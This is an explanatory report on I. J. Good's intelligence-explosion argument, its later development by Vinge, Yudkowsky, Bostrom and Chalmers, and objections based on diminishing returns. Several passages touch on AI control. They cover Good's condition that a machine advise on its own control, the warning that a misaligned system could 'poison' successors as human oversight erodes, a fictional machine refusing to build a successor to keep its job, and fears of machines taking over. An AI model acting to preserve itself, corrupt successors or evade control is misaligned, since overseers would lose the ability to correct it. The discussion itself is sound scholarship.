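# The intelligence explosion: I. J. Good's argument, the conditions for it, and whether its gains would spread across the economy

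## What an intelligence explosion is, and the terms needed to discuss it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems help to build better AI systems and years of progress take months or less. The statistician I. J. Good introduced the phrase in 1965. For decades the idea had no real machine to attach to. That has changed: at the companies developing AI, most new code now comes from AI systems, as Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

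The first question about an intelligence explosion is whether AI that builds AI would speed up its own progress. The second is whether the gains would then reach every industry at once. A yes to the first would not settle the second, because a laboratory could produce better software every week while hospitals and building sites carried on much as before. *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, concedes that even AI that designed its own successors would not, on its own, immediately change how factories or markets work. It adds that no amount of intelligence can reveal this year what a drug does over decades of use.

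### How developers make and improve an AI system

Today's leading systems are neural networks, which are layers of simple connected units with a number (a "weight") for the strength of each connection. A training procedure adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake, so programmers do not write out the rules the model follows. Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues describe the stages of training in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Developers first gather and clean data, much of it from the internet. Then, in pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

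The result has broad knowledge but is not yet a useful assistant. Post-training refines it, largely through reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Models learn to solve science problems and write code at this stage, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Developers then surround the model with "scaffolding", software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks as an agent. An improvement at any of these stages makes a better system, and some improvements require no new pretraining.

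All of this uses computing power, or "compute". Training compute goes into making a model, experimental compute into testing research ideas, and inference compute into running a finished model. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final training runs of released models. At two much smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the share was about 23% and 12%. The rest of the spending went to experiments, artificial training data and models that were never released.

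AI companies used to run their models mainly to serve customers. Once AI systems do research, running them (inference) also becomes a research expense and competes with experiments for the same chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) cite this figure in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, but they found no public data on what companies spend on inference for research relative to their other research costs. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that companies publish how they allocate compute.

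Developers can improve a model by using more compute or by using compute more efficiently. Algorithmic efficiency is higher when a developer needs less compute to reach a given level of performance. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, on a basic test of text prediction fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. The research group Epoch AI used a broader measure of capability and found that the training compute needed for the same result fell faster, about sixfold each year. The two figures measure slightly different things, and estimates of algorithmic progress vary a good deal.

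An efficiency gain lowers the cost of a task the AI could already do, while a capability gain lets it do a new one. Efficiency gains can lead to capability gains, since a developer who needs half the compute to train today's model can use the rest to train a stronger one. A company could also use an efficiency gain to run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips, but Chan and colleagues doubt that even a vast number of mediocre researchers could replace one genius. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) points out that several economic models of the subject measure only efficiency, so strictly speaking they describe a "labour explosion".

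Capability is also much harder to measure. Two common measures are the Epoch Capabilities Index, which puts results from many tests on one scale, and the time horizon, which comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled human would take to do the tasks that the system completes 50% of the time.

### Growth that slows, holds steady or speeds up

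Suppose some measure of AI starts at 1. Under linear growth, it gains the same amount every year. Under exponential growth, it multiplies by the same factor every year. Under faster-than-exponential growth, that factor itself rises. In the last column below, the measure doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, three times in the third and four times in the fourth.

| Years elapsed | Linear | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
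|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 | 64 |
| 4 | 5 | 16 | 1,024 |

The columns match after one year, but their doubling times differ. On the linear path, the first doubling takes one year, the second two years and the third four. On the exponential path, every doubling takes one year. In the last column, the doubling time shrinks from twelve months to six, then four, then three.

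The numbers in the last column stay finite however far one extends it, but if doubling times shrink quickly enough, growth reaches infinity at a finite date. This is called singular growth. Ord retells an example from the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. Computers double in speed in two years, and from then on programs running on those computers do the research for the next doubling. Because the programs now run twice as fast, the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, then three months, and the infinite series adds up to four years. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to behave this way. The model must stop fitting the world before the date at which it reaches infinity.

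Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on the scale. Chess programs have improved in roughly a straight line on the usual Elo scale. Their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same period, because an Elo rating is a logarithm of those odds. A claim that AI progress is accelerating therefore means little without a stated measure.

Economists describe these patterns with elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another, with everything else held fixed. If a laboratory hires 1% more researchers and makes 0.5% more improvements a year as a result, the elasticity is 0.5. If the elasticity stayed the same at every size, the laboratory would need four times as many researchers to make twice as many improvements a year.

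An intelligence explosion depends on how the yearly gain responds to the level already reached. An index that stands at 100 and gains 10 points a year is growing at 10%. If it later reaches 200 and gains 20 points a year, growth is still 10%, so the elasticity of the gain with respect to the level is 1 and the path is exponential. A gain of 15 points would mean that growth had slowed to 7.5%, with an elasticity below 1. A gain of 30 points would mean that growth had accelerated to 15%, with an elasticity above 1. Cunningham and colleagues report that in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, the elasticity is well below 1 when the number of researchers is held fixed. Steady progress in these industries has taken ever more research effort.

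### From feedback loops to explosions

A feedback loop exists when a system's output later becomes an input to it. Most technologies have one. Steel is used to make the machinery in steelworks, for example, and programmers use software to write software. Each loop has a generation time, which is how long one round takes. Ord's examples for AI range from seconds for redesigning a scaffold, to months for better pretraining, to decades for replacing the technology that prints chips.

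Recursive self-improvement is AI contributing to the building of better AI. Authors disagree about how much it must contribute. Anthropic reserves the term for a system that designs and develops its successor with full autonomy, and says no such system existed in mid-2026. Ord applies it to any AI contribution, from a small part of the work to all of it, whether or not the gains last. This report uses Ord's broader sense and adds "full" when people no longer do any of the work.

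Full automation of AI research means that AI does all of the work, from engineering tasks, such as writing code and supervising training runs, to deciding which experiments are worth running. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish this from automatability, the point at which AI could match or exceed the improvements made by human researchers at the same cost. A company might pass that point and still keep its researchers because of regulation or slowness to change.

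Both notions concern who does the work, whereas self-sustaining acceleration concerns the pace. It means that AI progress keeps speeding up with no growth in the number of human researchers or in computing power, so the loop alone keeps the elasticity just described above 1. The acceleration can be gradual, and doubling times that fell from 24 months to 23 and then 22 would qualify.

The phrase "intelligence explosion" has two meanings in current work. Cunningham and colleagues define it as singular growth, in which AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. Chan and colleagues mean a dramatic AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. This report uses the second meaning because it could happen in a finite world. It is also vaguer, and Chan and colleagues admit that nobody has yet turned it into a precise test. A software intelligence explosion is one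 driven by better algorithms, data and code alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Chan and colleagues concentrate on this version because a company can put improved software back to work almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction. They say a software explosion requires self-sustaining acceleration, though the slow example above shows that such acceleration is not enough.

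Explosive economic growth means very fast or accelerating growth in output, the goods and services an economy produces. Some authors use the phrase for growth whose rate keeps rising, others for growth of 30% a year or more. A rise from 2% to 3% to 4% fits the first definition but not the second, and the reverse is true of a steady 30%. Better AI raises output through diffusion, the spread of a technology into use by firms, public bodies and households. AI might also improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues model a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at finding algorithmic improvements, where results are easy to check, while the abilities that most of the economy needs do not keep up.

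### Hard cases

Chip-design software runs on chips it helped to design. Better chips make the software faster, and faster software helps engineers design better chips, which creates a feedback loop. This loop becomes recursive self-improvement only if the software contains AI and the chips go on to train or run AI, which has begun to happen. The loop is decades old but has not caused an intelligence explosion, because the chip industry has needed more and more research effort to keep up its pace. Chan and colleagues suggest that AI research might be different because, as AI takes over more of the tasks, each software advance speeds up more of the process, while a design tool speeds up only the part it was made for.

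Next, suppose that AI tools double the speed of research once and then help no further. Doublings that took twelve months now take six, and the time stays at six. After four years the measure in the table would stand at 256 instead of 16. This is recursive self-improvement, and it is valuable, but it is not self-sustaining acceleration, because growth has only moved to a steeper exponential. (A single twelvefold jump in speed would be harder to classify, because it would fit a year of progress into a month without any further acceleration.) Cunningham and colleagues think temporary spurts are likely, because AI will help with some parts of the work more than others and some parts have low ceilings. If a piece of chip-level code already runs at 50% of its possible efficiency, no researcher, human or AI, can more than double that efficiency.

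Real data show speed-ups of about this size. Epoch AI found that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two before, with the break in April 2024. "Reasoning" models, which work through a problem in explicit steps before answering, arrived at roughly that time, so a change of method may account for much of the speed-up. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models gained in one year what would earlier have taken two. METR credited 80% of that speed-up to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty, so its estimate is much closer to a measure of AI speeding up its own development. Still, one doubling of speed could be a single step or the start of a series, and we would need several successive doubling times to know which.

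In the last case, a laboratory has automated everything but its progress still slows down. The definitions allow this, although Good's argument appears to rule it out. If each improvement makes the next one sufficiently harder to find, a growing workforce of AI researchers will not keep up, and doublings might take six months, then eight, then eleven. The laboratory would have full recursive self-improvement without self-sustaining acceleration. Its progress might start with a burst, because Chan and colleagues estimate that one leading company's chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers, while such companies now employ thousands of people. Whether the burst would fade depends on the returns to research, *r*, which is the number of times a technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If *r* is below 1, fully automated research slows down. Central estimates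 from past AI research put *r* above 1, and Chan and colleagues use them to calculate that each doubling would take about 76% as long as the one before.

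## I. J. Good's argument of 1965 and how it was developed

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British mathematician who spent most of his career on statistics. In May 1941 he joined Bletchley Park, Britain's wartime codebreaking centre, where Alan Turing led the work on breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher. Good described the work in *A Conversation with I. J. Good* (Banks, 1996), an interview with the statistician David Banks. Turing's method was Bayesian. The codebreakers gave each guess about the cipher machine's settings a probability and revised it as evidence came in. Good proposed scoring the evidence in a coarser unit, which he reckoned halved the time this work took. From 1943 he worked on a second German cipher using Colossus, one of the first large electronic computers.

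Good and Turing also talked at Bletchley about machine intelligence and automatic chess. Turing (1951) presented the subject to the public in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme. He expected that machines able to learn would before long outstrip human abilities, and that at some stage they would take control. Good added the idea that machines would design better machines, which Turing's argument did not rely on. In his own references, Good traces this idea to a book review he published in 1951.

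Good spelled out the idea in a lecture at an IBM laboratory in December 1958, which IBM printed the next year. IBM had asked him to evaluate the Perceptron, an early neural network devised by the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt, and most of Good (1959), *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, is about that machine and the brain. Near the end, he imagines building a machine that is "good enough", for perhaps $100 million, and using it to design a better one. He says an "explosion" will then clearly occur. He writes that people would no longer need to work, and that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race. He thought it important to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

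In the lecture, Good also guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a "critical size", so the world would go quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many. He favoured work on simulating intelligence with ordinary computers because it would lengthen this transition and give people a chance to adapt.

Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, described the route in stages. Engineers would first build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably match a human baby, and spending a small percentage more would produce a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than in any science before.

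Good also had doubts. He wrote in a note that a brain above a certain size might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can grow too large. He also thought machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case computers would retrieve information and translate languages but never do inspired work, though he considered it "odds on" that there was no such ceiling. An editor added in brackets that some scientific problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would take a very long time over them. This is an early form of the objection that ideas get harder to find.

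### The argument in the 1965 paper

Good based his best-known paper on two talks, one at a conference on biocommunications in Los Angeles in October 1962 and the other at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft that April and amended it slightly in May 1964. The paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965), begins: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine."

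Good defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of these activities, so such a machine could design even better machines. Good says this would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind. He concludes that people would never need to invent anything after the first ultraintelligent machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

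By Good's definition, the machine surpasses everyone at every intellectual activity, so it also surpasses them at designing machines. His claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow needs more support. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 points to some measure of intelligence, the next adds 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, yet the total gain never reaches 20 points. An explosion requires improvements that stay large enough and come quickly enough, and Good estimates neither their size nor their speed in the passage.

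Good argued that ultraintelligence would lie only a short way beyond human ability. The computer pioneer B. V. Bowden had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine with a man's intelligence, because having children was an easier way to make a human brain. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary intellect would be uneconomical, but replied that if someone could build one, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. He gave no evidence for the factor of two, but people still make the underlying argument that there is no obvious reason for machine intelligence to stop at the human level.

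Good mentions a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He answers that the machine could instead improve itself gradually by acquiring new equipment. The 1965 text therefore already contains both versions of the loop, in which a machine either builds a successor or upgrades itself.

Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition of docility. The condition is odd because Good assumed that the machine would have to tell people how to control it, which makes their safety depend on advice from the thing they are trying to control. He expected instructors to teach the machine much as one teaches a child, by rewarding and punishing it. That explains how the machine might learn, but not how anyone less intelligent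 could check what it told them.

### The brain as a guide to the machine

Most of the paper is about the brain. Good expected the first ultraintelligent machine to contain a vast artificial neural network, partly because the brain does so much in parallel. He put the human cortex at about five billion neurons, each with thousands of connections, with a great many neurons working at once. Computers might soon run a million times faster than a neuron, but they did very little in parallel. He thought it fairly probable that the machine would need to be "ultraparallel", and suggested using tiny radio transmitters and receivers to avoid the wiring.

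Good modified a theory of the psychologist Donald Hebb to explain how such a network could think. In Hebb's account, a thought corresponds to a "cell assembly", a large group of neurons that stays active as a unit for up to half a second and suppresses competing assemblies. Good added "subassemblies", smaller and more tightly connected groups that remain active for about ten seconds after the assembly breaks up. The subassemblies still active from recent thoughts help determine which assembly comes next.

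His example was a man who can recite hundreds of digits of pi. If the brain had one assembly for each digit, the assembly for 4 could not by itself determine the next digit, because 4 is followed by different digits in different places. Six consecutive digits would be enough if no run of six occurred twice in the stretch he had memorised. Subassemblies die out at different rates, so the ones still active depend on which digits came recently and in what order, and together they determine the next digit.

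Good argued that storing meanings saves space and connections, and that an expensive machine would need this saving as much as a brain does. Suppose a person could express each proposition in a hundred different sentences. A brain that stored sentences would need a hundred times as many entries as one that stored meanings, and 10,000 times as many links between pairs of entries.

The subassembly theory plays no part in later versions of the explosion argument. Good's broader expectations about design have proved much more accurate. He described an artificial neural network that learns by strengthening and weakening its connections, needs no complete theory of meaning from its designers, and handles ordinary language easily. The systems that AI companies now build largely fit this description, except that they don't use the radio transmitters he proposed.

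### What the machine would be worth

Since the machine would be very expensive, Good asked what it would be worth. The economist C. F. Carter had put the value to the world of John Maynard Keynes at £100 billion or more. Good valued an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times as much, or £100,000 trillion. He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely but might also make it redundant.

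Good calculated that simulating every neuron in a brain at ten dollars each would cost about $100 billion. He doubted that anyone would put up more than a "millikeynes", or £100 million, and thought even that might be hard to raise without first building the machine. On his figures, a one-in-a-billion chance of success would have justified that sum, provided the machine's value turned out to be positive. The figures are partly a joke, but investors now use similar reasoning in earnest. According to Chan and colleagues, AI companies are investing more, as a share of American output, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

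When Good put a value on the machine, he said little about how its benefits would arrive. He wrote that it would transform society "in an unimaginable way". He was more specific in his 1962 chapter, where he wrote that medicine would make giant strides every month, that robots run by the main machines would cause unemployment, and that the machines would have to suggest economic policies to make up for problems they had created. He treated the spread of these gains as a result of the explosion and did not ask what might delay that spread.

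### The forecast, and a change of mind

Good's predicted dates were wrong. In the IBM lecture he guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, multiplied or divided by one and a half, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1988. In 1962 he named 1978. In the 1965 paper he was more cautious, writing that it was "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. These errors suggest that he underestimated how hard the first machine would be to build. They don't test his claim about what would happen afterwards, because that claim assumes the machine exists.

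Late in life Good also reversed the paper's opening sentence. In 1998, after winning an award for computer pioneers, he wrote a short autobiographical note in the third person, saying he now suspected that "survival" in that sentence should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over, and he compared people to lemmings. Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, quotes the note from a copy he got from Good's longtime assistant.

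Barrat is the only source for the note, though the IEEE Computer Society's *Irving John (Jack) Good* lists the award. The note is also consistent with Good's published work. He had raised the possibility of extermination in the IBM lecture, and *Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) called for an association to deal with the dangers. By 1998 he had come to think the bad outcome was more likely, and he blamed rivalry between countries. In 1962 he had hoped that an American and a Russian machine would meet at a summit conference and decide to merge, under the control of the United Nations.

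### From Solomonoff to Bostrom

Good did not say how long an explosion would take. In 1985, Ray Solomonoff gave the calculation described earlier, in which each doubling takes half as long as the last. The roboticist Hans Moravec later wrote simple equations for a similar feedback between computing power and the knowledge needed to increase it.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its other common name, the "singularity", in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). He took the word from a remark by the mathematician John von Neumann about ever-accelerating technical progress, but changed its meaning to centre on superhuman intelligence. Without such intelligence, he thought, the world would get a glut of technical riches that it never properly absorbed. He also widened the range of routes, suggesting that superhuman intelligence might come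 from a single computer, large networks, close links between people and computers, or biology. He said he would be surprised if it arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

Vinge quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, but rejected that condition. A machine of the kind Good described would not be a human tool, he argued, any more than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. Good's condition thus became a separate problem, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist, made his main subject. In *Creating Friendly AI* (2001) he asked how to give a machine goals that it would keep while it rewrote itself. The machine he had in mind was a "seed AI", a program that understands and improves its own source code, then uses each improvement to find more. Good's machine acquired new equipment, whereas a seed AI could in principle improve a great deal on the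 computer it already had. In this report's terms, it would cause a software intelligence explosion.

In 2008 Yudkowsky compared self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. If each generation of neutrons in a reactor is 0.99 times the size of the last, the reaction has almost stopped after 500 generations. If the factor is 1.01, the number of neutrons has grown about 145-fold. A tiny change in the reactor's design separates the two cases, and Yudkowsky concluded that slow progress by human researchers did not guarantee slow progress once AI was improving itself. He also thought that the future might depend mainly on the makeup of the first mind to cross the threshold. The comparison recalls Good's "critical size", but each improvement to an AI system may be harder to find than the one before, whereas neutrons do not find it harder to split atoms as the reaction goes on.

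Yudkowsky (2013) took up that difficulty in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He identified the central question as the return on "cognitive reinvestment". An AI system does intellectual work that makes it larger, faster or better designed, and the improved system then does more work. The outcome depends on how much extra intellectual work each round yields. Yudkowsky looked for evidence in the evolution of the human brain, among other places, and called the matter an open problem. He also distinguished a local explosion, inside one project, from one distributed across many. The economist Robin Hanson had argued with him at length about the local kind, in exchanges published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013).

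The philosopher Nick Bostrom put the question into a single ratio in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system. Recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort a given gain requires. The earlier index gained 10 points a year at level 100. If the system's own contribution has doubled the total effort by level 200 and recalcitrance has not changed, the index gains 20 points a year and growth stays at 10%. If recalcitrance has also doubled, the gain stays at 10 points a year and growth slows to 5%. Growth speeds up only if effort rises by a larger percentage than the system's level does, or if recalcitrance falls.

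The formula is close to a definition, because one can always explain slow progress by saying that recalcitrance must have been high. It becomes informative only when someone measures recalcitrance separately, as researchers try to do when they estimate the returns to research. The formula does improve on Good's account by covering the period before a machine can do everything itself, since optimization power includes the work of the human developers and of the outside world. Bostrom called the moment when the system's own efforts become the main source of improvement the "crossover".

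### From one machine to an automated research company

Good, Yudkowsky in his early work and, to a large extent, Bostrom pictured a single machine that becomes able to improve itself. Current systems do not fit this picture well. Neither a programmer nor the model itself can read through the model's weights and correct them like lines of code, so building a substantially better system usually takes new experiments and more training. To improve AI, an AI system has to take part in that work, so it is now a company's whole research process that improves itself.

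Good partly anticipated this in 1962, when he wrote that machines able to communicate quickly could act as one, and that whether they were one machine or several would be a matter of definition. Thousands of copies of a model, each running experiments and sharing the results, are an example of such machines.

Chan and colleagues published the fullest current statement of the argument in September 2026. The paper's 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the founders of modern neural network research, and Andrew Barto, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic are also authors, as are economists, a philosopher and specialists in AI policy. The list shows that prominent researchers now take seriously an idea that for decades was discussed mainly in speculative essays and at a few small institutes. It is weaker evidence that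 an explosion will happen. Pachocki and Clark know the research process from inside, but they also work for companies that are trying to automate it.

The proposed loop has two parts. As AI systems become better and faster at AI research, they enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. Good's machine had to surpass everyone at every intellectual activity before the loop could begin. In this version, the systems need only be good at AI research, and the loop can start while they do part of the work and strengthen as they take over more. Chan and colleagues expect AI research to be automated before most other work because it is mainly digital, has many clear measures of success and is the work that AI companies know best. They think AI could become superhuman in a few fields long before it does so in general. That makes the loop easier to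 start than Good's version, but it could produce only the narrow kind of acceleration described earlier.

The authors make a more cautious claim than Good, who wrote that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow. They hold that AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it, and that preliminary evidence suggests an explosion could follow. They name four sources of friction: diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes, such as long training runs, that take time whether people or AI run them. They find mixed evidence on some of these and almost none on others. They want governments to require companies to report on the automation of their research, to develop ways of slowing or steering an explosion, and to prepare for its effects.

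Their discussion of control raises a harder form of Good's docility condition. In 1965, the machine had only to give honest advice about itself. They warn that in an automated company, where each generation of systems helps to build the next, a misaligned system, one whose aims differ from what its developers intended, could "poison" its successors. As people do less of the research, they may also lose the expertise needed to notice. The nearest modern equivalent of asking the machine how to control it is using AI systems to oversee other AI systems, which the authors consider an unsolved problem. They judge that the productivity gains from automation have not yet reached the level needed to set off an explosion, but that the newest systems are probably getting close.

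## The premises of the argument and the philosophical objections to them

Good's 1965 passage goes from a single machine to an explosion in a few sentences, so anyone who doubts the conclusion has trouble finding the step to reject. The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, broke the passage into numbered premises. By "AI" he means a system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than any human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His argument runs:

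1. AI will exist before long.
2. If AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after.
3. If AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long.

Every line of Chalmers's argument includes the condition "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create other intelligent systems, such as a war, a shortage of resources, a ban or unwillingness. Chalmers thought unwillingness and deliberate prevention were the most likely defeaters. He did not define the term to include everything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make the conclusion almost trivial.

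Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. His conclusion would therefore be true even if superintelligence arrived forty years after human-level AI and years of progress were never compressed into months. To get a faster sequence, he also assumes that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain.

Chalmers defends premise 1 partly by arguing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should manage it much sooner. An opponent can answer that evolution needed enormous luck, or a history too complex to repeat. Other critics, including the philosopher John Searle, hold that a machine could copy a brain's behaviour without having a mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence only by what a system does, since a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the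 world whether or not it understood anything.

Premise 2 depends on how people build the first human-level system. Chalmers calls a method "extendible" if people can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible, since parents have no obvious way to improve the process to have more intelligent children. Copying a brain neuron by neuron has a similar problem, because making the copy more exact does not make it more intelligent. Machine learning is extendible, since developers can improve the learning algorithm or run it for longer. The leading systems of 2026 come from machine learning, which supports Chalmers on this point.

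### The proportionality thesis

Premise 3 is the hardest to defend. It rests on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Suppose people score 100 on some scale and the best machine they can build scores 110. The machine is 10% more intelligent than its designers, so it should be able to design a machine at least 10% better than they can, with a score of at least 121. That machine can design one that scores 133, and so on.

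Chalmers names the obvious way for this to fail, which is that the gains shrink with each generation. A 10% gain might lead to only a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. The table compares that case with constant gains and with gains that shrink more slowly.

| Generation | Every gain is 10% | Each gain is 90% of the last | Each gain is half the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
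| 1 | 110 | 110 | 110 |
| 2 | 121 | 120 | 116 |
| 3 | 133 | 130 | 118 |
| 10 | 259 | 188 | 121 |
| 50 | 11,739 | 264 | 121 |
| Limit | none | 265 | 121 |

The chain in the last column never reaches 122. If the first gain is *g* and each later gain is a fixed fraction *ρ* of the one before, the gains add up to *g*/(1 − *ρ*). Because the gains compound, the final level is somewhat below the starting level multiplied by *e* raised to that sum. If *g* is 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.5, the sum is only 0.2. If *g* stays at 0.1 and *ρ* is 0.99, the sum is 10, and the chain levels off at about 17,000 times its starting level.

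A critic therefore has to show that gains shrink fast enough to stop the chain while it is still near the human level, not just that they shrink. Chalmers likewise says the thesis need only hold for as many generations as it takes to reach superintelligence. The table counts generations, not years, so even the first column implies acceleration over time only if each generation arrives sooner than the last.

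Chalmers offers one example in support of the thesis. He suggests that the difference in design ability between Alan Turing and an average person was relatively small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person would have designed nothing of importance. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) objects that this is a single observation from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it cannot show that returns stay high over a long series of improvements. He adds that many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but far worse at designing computers, so greater intelligence can exist without greater design ability. Replacing "intelligence" with "design ability" throughout does not rescue the example, because Turing's machines could not design anything.

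Those objections defeat the example, but they leave the thesis unsupported, not refuted. The thesis has had surprisingly little attention. In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers answered 26 commentaries on his paper in 2012 and said he was mildly disappointed that none had concentrated on the premise he considered most open to attack.

Bostrom's fastest scenario depends on an even stronger assumption, that recalcitrance falls as intelligence rises, so each improvement makes the next one easier. In this model, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, reaches a thousand times its starting level at 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18. Bostrom justified the assumption by supposing that the capacity of computer systems had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort. Thorstad points out that the effort was not constant. Between 1971 and 2014 the productivity of semiconductor research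 fell eighteenfold, and the industry kept up its pace by spending far more on research. By that record, recalcitrance rises, which removes the basis for the model's infinite growth.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

The scores in the table rest on the assumption that intelligence can be measured and compared between a person and a machine. The computer scientist Toby Walsh questioned this in 2016, in a set of objections collected in the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018). Chalmers concedes that if his argument works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one, where levels of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 become 2, 3 and 4. He needs only a scale on which "far beyond human" keeps its ordinary meaning.

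He also restates the argument without the word "intelligence". This version requires a capacity, G, such that systems with more of G can create systems with still more of it. It also requires a capacity people care about, H, that rises when G rises enough. G might be programming ability and H the ability to solve scientific problems. If both conditions hold and no defeater intervenes, both G and H explode.

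This version is better than the original because it doesn't require a definition of intelligence, and researchers can measure programming ability directly. But an explosion could be of limited interest if programming ability soared while other abilities, such as making peace, did not. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He guessed that abilities would correlate enough to make any explosion interesting, but called the extent of the correlation an open question. The same doubt applies to the wider economy, since a system that is good at AI research may not be good at nursing.

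Walsh also questioned why the human level should be a special threshold. It need not be one, and Chalmers allows that a system whose general ability is well below human level could start the process if it could improve itself or design better systems. The human level matters mainly because people do the research now, and a machine has to match them at that work before it can replace them.

### One mind or a whole culture

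François Chollet, a machine-learning researcher, criticized the idea of a single improving mind in a 2017 essay, *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his view, what a person can do depends on their body, surroundings and education, and most human problem-solving ability lies in culture, including books, tools and institutions, so a better brain on its own would achieve little. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) similarly distinguishes intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", the broader ability to solve problems using aids such as tools. Human intelligence has not changed much, so gains in techne must account for most of what people can do now but could not do in the past.

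Yudkowsky answered in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he worked. Chollet had complained that believers treat intelligence as a superpower with almost supernatural effects. Yudkowsky replied that this is a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human. He added that the civilisation of 2017 could be said to have "magic" from the standpoint of 1517. The chimpanzee comparison is a fair reply, because no amount of schooling gives a chimpanzee human abilities. The comparison with 1517 supports Chollet's case at least as much as Yudkowsky's, since people then had much the same brains as people in 2017.

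Chollet also appealed to the "no free lunch" theorem, a result in optimisation that no method beats brute-force search on random instances of a problem. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected strongly and considers the result trivial. Nobody needs a machine that is good at random problems. The problems scientists and engineers face have structure, and a system that learns it can do much better than brute force.

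The cultural objection is strongest against Good's solitary machine. Current models learn from an enormous share of what people have written, use software tools, and run in large numbers inside companies that already have laboratories and staff, so they start with much of the culture that Chollet said a lone mind would lack. His objection still applies in part, because progress may depend on things outside the model, such as experiments and the exchange of ideas among different people.

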